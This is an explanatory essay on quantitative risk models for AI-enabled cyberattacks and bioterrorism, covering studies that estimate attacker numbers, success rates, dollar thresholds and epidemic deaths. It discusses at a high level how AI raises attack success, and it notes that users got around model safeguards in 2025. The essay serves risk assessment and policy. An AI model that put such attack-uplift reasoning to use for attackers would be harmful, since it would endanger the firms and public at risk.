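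Reviewers can do little with verbal ratings alone because, as thezvi observes, "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions. Two people may rate the same risk differently even if they agree about every fact. The figures for new weapons were much easier to criticize. thezvi argues that large states would be much more likely than 10% to attempt such a weapon if they thought they could succeed, that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, and that 5% to 20% per decade is far too low for the chance that a finished weapon gets out. Anthropic could answer each of these points with evidence, and could also say how many threat actors it had in mind, which was thezvi's simplest question.

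## Estimating harm from modelled attackers

Anthropic's three-step estimate for new weapons is a small risk model that combines the two framings. Researchers have built much larger models with the same structure. They name an attacker and an attack route, estimate how much harm such attacks do without AI, adjust that estimate for what AI adds, and sum the results over all the attackers and routes they cover.

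Suppose gangs attack small firms 200 times a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is 200 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $20 million a year. With AI, the gangs make 300 attempts a year and 8% of them succeed, so the expected harm is 300 × 0.08 × $2 million, or $48 million a year. The table shows the effects of the extra attempts and the higher success rate separately.

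| Case | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 5% | $20 million | – |
| AI adds attempts only | 300 | 5% | $30 million | $10 million |
| AI improves success only | 200 | 8% | $32 million | $12 million |
| AI does both | 300 | 8% | $48 million | $28 million |

Of the extra $28 million, $10 million comes from the increase in attempts alone and $12 million from the higher success rate alone. The other $6 million comes from the two together, because the 100 extra attempts also succeed more often. An uplift trial measures only the change in success rate, so a company that relied on one would find just $12 million of the extra harm.

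### Six steps from an attacker to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success does.
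3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation to get a range of yearly losses.

An assessor who completed all six could say, for example, that if an AI model scores above a certain level, we can be 90% confident that the expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. The researchers designed the method for harms that follow a definite sequence of events, and do not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

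In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), largely the same team applied the steps to nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a state agency stealing missile designs. The team placed the attackers on RAND's five tiers, favoured attacks with a long record, and left out combinations it thought unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. It counted only economic losses, although an attack on a power grid or a hospital could also kill people.

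In the scenario that got the most attention, a gang of about ten people with around $1 million breaks into a small or medium-sized firm through a flaw in its public website. The gang copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals, and demands about $100,000.

To estimate the chance that such an attack succeeds, Murray and colleagues divided it into tactics from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into the network, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. They assumed that the gang must succeed at every tactic in the scenario, which gives:

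chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of succeeding at one tactic after succeeding at those before it. These chances multiply, so modest help with every tactic has a large combined effect. If an attack requires five tactics, each with a 60% chance of success, it succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI raised each chance to 70%, the attack would succeed about 17% of the time.

The team represented each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. The arrows lead from the AI's benchmark scores to the number of attackers, their success at each tactic and the damage they do. Once an analyst fixes the scores, a computer picks a value for each quantity from the range an expert thinks possible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. All the values in a run come from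 the same expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about everything, the pessimism affects the whole run instead of being averaged with other experts' estimates at each step.

The scores came from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither tests how well AI can deceive people, which is a gap in a study that includes two phishing scenarios.

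### What the experts and the language model estimated

Murray and colleagues ran a modified Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, a total of 50 judgements. Each judgement included a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay within that range.

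This took so much of the experts' time that the team did it for only one scenario. For the other eight, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. The estimates were higher still for a future AI that could solve every benchmark task the study used. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across scenarios. The tactics that improved most tended to be getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

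In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state, the estimated harm fell. The language model reasoned that AI might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But part of the fall is an artefact of how the risk model turns guesses into averages. For quantities such as the number of attacks, it uses this formula:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

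Suppose the best guess without AI is 10 attacks a year, with a range of 5 to 75 and an average of 20. The language model's best guess with AI is 12, but its range is only 8 to 16, so the average falls to 12. The calculated number of attacks has dropped by 40% even though the best guess went up. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

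Both experts and the language model assessed the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average and by at most 15%, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the language model's. If the language model's estimates were similarly conservative for the other eight scenarios, the results for those scenarios are too low.

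The experts also disagreed. In their simulations, the average harm was higher than the harm in most runs, because a minority of runs produced very large values. An assessor who reported only this average would mainly be reporting what the most worried experts thought possible.

The experts' reasons are more informative than their numbers. Some doubted that AI would bring in many new gangs, because the main obstacle to joining the ransomware business is trust. The group LockBit, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone using old ransomware code that anyone can download. Some expected gangs to attack far more often once AI did the slow technical work, while others thought gangs would hold back to avoid attracting attention. Nobody could say with confidence whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom.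 Better benchmarks would help answer that, but would do little to settle how criminals choose partners or how much risk they will take.

Some experts also made simple mistakes. One expert's estimate for the AI case was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The team advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions.

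### A threshold in dollars

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) looked for a minimum threshold that every AI company could share and an outsider could check. They started from expected harm, calculated as in the small-firm example by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the resulting loss. They calculated the harm that AI adds on each of ten routes and summed the results. The routes cover five tiers of people who use AI to attack others, adapted from RAND's scheme for people who steal model weights.

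For the baseline, they used a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The table shows how they divided this estimate and how much they think public access to an AI as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add.

| Attacker tier | Typical attacks | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing for passwords, simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
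| 2 | Invoice fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| 4 | Unknown software flaws, attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, national-scale attacks | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |

The additions come to $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues then multiplied the harm at each tier by an exposure factor to account for how the developer releases the AI.

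| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Almost 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

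The factor for vetted customers is highest for the most capable attackers, because a state agency can pass as a legitimate business more easily than an amateur can. To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. An auditor could use this target to assess the developer, asking how many false identities get through the vetting, how often someone gets around the filters and how well the developer protects the weights.

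The dollar figures are much weaker. The exposure factors, the rates at which AI adds attempts, and the division of the $500 billion among the ten routes are all the authors' judgements, made without measurements. The large share that goes to simple crime is therefore an assumption rather than a finding. The authors also had two estimates of how often a skilled gang completes an intrusion. They used 60%, which came from a test of Mythos Preview on a simulated network, rather than 8.4%, which came from multiplying the probabilities of the steps in Murray's ransomware scenario.

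The total also counts only the extra attacks that AI makes possible. In the small-firm example, this method would count 100 new attempts at an 8% success rate, or $16 million, and leave out the $12 million from existing attacks that now succeed more often. If attackers who were already active in the lower three tiers reached the success rates assumed for new attackers, the added harm would rise by another $96.5 billion. On the other hand, the total does not account for defenders' use of AI. If better defences removed three-quarters of the added harm in the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

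The $1 billion benchmark also doesn't match the figure it is compared with. Anterola and colleagues took it from California's SB 53, where it refers to the damage from a single incident, and compared it with a yearly worldwide total. Most of that total comes from crimes that each cost between $10,000 and $550,000. A year of phishing could exceed the benchmark many times over without a single event that the law would call catastrophic. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the $1 billion as a rough guide to scale.

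Another problem is that the total depends very little on how good the AI is at breaking into networks. If Mythos Preview had failed the simulated intrusion every time, the total would still be $49.9 billion, because the figures for phishing and fraud do not depend on that test. The calculation would also put a far less capable AI well over the $1 billion line.

The authors' proposed threshold for cyber risk avoids these problems because its "justification does not depend on the dollar calculation." A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its AI could complete a 32-step attack on the simulated company network within a fixed computing budget. No AI released before 2026 had done so, and the authors think the change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is clear enough to serve as a threshold.

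They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't determine the result. But with the kind of interval they chose, a single success in any number of runs meets that condition. Requiring, say, three successes in 20 runs would prevent this.

The authors' scores end in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. In the UK AI Security Institute's December tests, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a much better defended network on every run they completed. Raising the success rate in the authors' calculation from 60% to 100% would increase the total only to $79.9 billion. The proposed floor is more outdated than this estimate because it doesn't distinguish an AI that sometimes takes over a weakly defended network from one that reliably takes over a well-defended one. The authors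 also suggest higher levels, for finding software flaws without help and for breaking into hardened targets, and these now matter more than the floor.

### Revising the estimate as evidence arrives

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose thresholds that would change with the evidence. They find that many existing thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little connection to attack data. They recommend Bayesian networks because an analyst can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion in one network and revise it as new evidence arrives.

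In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new AI doubles the success rate of phishing emails, which is normally 5%. The expected success rate is therefore 6%. The company runs an experiment that would give a positive result 90% of the time if the AI had this effect, and 30% of the time if it did not. The result is positive. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI has the effect is now 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%, and the expected success rate is about 7.1%. If the company had set its limit at 7%, it would now have to act, even though there is still a 57% chance that the AI makes no difference.

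Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study and do not propose a single definitive threshold. Two incidents they describe show why estimates need frequent revision. In early 2025, a criminal with little technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand payment. By November, Anthropic had reported a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. An assessor who assumed in January that only skilled teams could run complicated intrusions would have been badly wrong before the end of the year.

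### Biology without base rates

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin for a numerical threshold. Cybercrime analysts can compare each part of the formula with records of real attacks. But for sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts in modern times is close to zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three carefully, but they have no outcomes to check the estimates against.

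There is also no good equivalent of the simulated network. A suitable test would cover the whole route from planning to release, still be difficult for the best AI, and have the backing of several independent groups. The authors found no test that met all three criteria. Trials in which people plan a complete attack come closest, but only Anthropic had run the kind the authors wanted, and other groups can't repeat it.

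Even the structure of the calculation can be disputed. If an attacker must complete every stage, one very difficult stage keeps the overall chance of success low, however much AI helps with the rest. But an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage. With three independent routes that each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. An assessor who considered only one route would put it at 10%. Anterola and colleagues think there are several routes both to obtaining a pathogen and to releasing it, so the practical obstacles may protect people less than a one-route calculation would imply.

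They describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their answers. The threshold might apply if AI at least doubled the chance of success at the 90th percentile of the simulated cases. The help would have to come at the practical stages that now stop attackers. Otherwise, a developer could cross the threshold because its AI was good at planning, where AI is already strong and further improvement may change little.

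*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, gives numerical estimates for one narrow scenario, in which a person acting alone or in a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. It considers a hypothetical AI that has passed two tests. In a trial, the AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helped people write attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. The main estimates assume no further safeguards.

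The calculation multiplies the number of people of each type by the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about 20%, and by the number of deaths if it does, which could range from 100,000 to 10 million.

| Estimate | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | People with science or engineering degrees | Other people |
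|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. With AI, the 90% range is 0.15% to 13% for the yearly chance and 1,200 to 305,000 for expected deaths a year. If AI also helped people discover dangerous new viruses, the central estimate would be 50,000 deaths a year.

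The table also shows how AI could change who the likely attacker is. Multiplying its rows, before allowing for people the authorities would stop, gives the expected number of capable people who try each year. Without AI, biologists with PhDs account for just over half of them. With AI, people with ordinary science and engineering degrees account for about 70%, so a developer that vetted only professional biologists would miss most of the likely attackers.

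Much of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that AI would double the share of non-specialists who try, perhaps because the task would look more achievable. Without that doubling, the expected number of capable people who try would be about 45% lower. No trial could ethically test how many people would decide to attempt mass murder. The assumption about skill can be tested, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no such gain with mid-2025 AI.

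Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their central figures were a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and from 2,000 to 8,000 expected deaths. This is some reassurance that the original estimate was not an outlier. But the reviewers had already seen that estimate, and Murray and colleagues warn that experts who review a finished risk model may stay too close to its numbers.

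The ranges with and without AI overlap, since the upper end without AI is 1.4% a year, above the central estimate with it. But most of the uncertainty is the same in both cases, so the overlap does not imply that AI could easily make no difference. For example, someone who thinks would-be attackers are unusually common will give high figures with and without AI, and may still think that AI multiplies the risk by seven.

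Righetti converts the 12,000 additional deaths into about $100 billion a year and suggests this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The units don't match, as with the comparison between world cybercrime and SB 53. OpenAI's definition describes how bad an outcome would be, while the $100 billion is an average over many years, nearly all of them without an epidemic.

### What the record can correct

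Cybercrime estimates are uncertain too, but their errors are easier to find. In 2024, the FBI received 859,532 complaints reporting losses of $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues used as the worldwide total. Much of the gap is crime outside the United States or crime that victims never report, though nobody knows exactly how much. Still, there are enough attacks to show whether a forecast is badly wrong. In the small-firm example, the forecast is ten successful attacks a year without AI and 24 with it. An insurer covering all the firms could probably tell within a year or two which number was closer, but would find it harder to show that AI was the cause.

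No comparable check is possible for biology. On Righetti's central estimates, the chance of going 50 years without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 93% without AI and about 60% with it, so 50 years without one would only slightly favour the lower estimate of risk.

Counts of past attacks can't be used to estimate the risk of a kind of attack that has never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. The baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by ten to account for AI still gives zero. The assessor has to estimate an absolute number from scratch, which is much harder than estimating how much a known number would rise.

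The risk models also do not predict how gangs would switch routes when a defence improves. Anterola and colleagues add up their ten routes as if they were separate, although one criminal may use a password stolen by another to plant ransomware. They suggest replacing the sum with an attack tree that shows these connections.

Murray and colleagues did not model defenders' responses, because they thought attackers were likely to adopt AI faster, and they assumed that attackers could use all of the AI's capabilities. That assumption was reasonable for 2025, when people could still get around most safeguards, but a developer can't use the results to tell how much its own safeguards reduce risk. The team says it could extend the risk model by estimating how defenders would react and how likely an attacker is to get unrestricted access.

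### The case for publishing a guess

The modellers' best reply to these objections is that people can check a guess only if it is explicit. A company that rates a risk as "low" has also made assumptions about how many people will try an attack and how often they will succeed, even if nobody wrote them down. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of "significantly" more harm is very hard to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, people can see that it failed and look for the faulty estimate.

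This reply is strong for cybercrime, where losses occur every year. For biology, critics can examine the reasoning but will probably never see it tested against events. But Righetti provides an online calculator that lets readers replace any of the estimates with their own. A terrorism researcher who thinks AI would not make anyone more willing to attack can enter the old figures for intent and see how much of the estimated risk remains.

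Murray and colleagues also argue that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop reliable methods, and that their own numbers are a first attempt for others to improve. The comparison is limited because engineers in those industries could learn from thousands of minor faults, and there are far fewer minor biological attacks to learn from. The team claims more modestly that its current results can help people decide which attacks to work on first. Even this use requires some care, because human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios. The estimates for the other eight came from a language model, which gave much lower figures than the experts in the one scenario where the two could be compared.

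The two biological analyses differ partly because they have different purposes. Anterola and colleagues wanted a line that an auditor could enforce, and an auditor could not use a range from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year to decide whether a company had crossed it. Righetti wanted to find out whether the danger was serious enough to justify targeted safeguards. The lower end of the range may be enough to justify them, since even 1,200 expected deaths a year would be a lot of harm to accept in order to leave out a filter.
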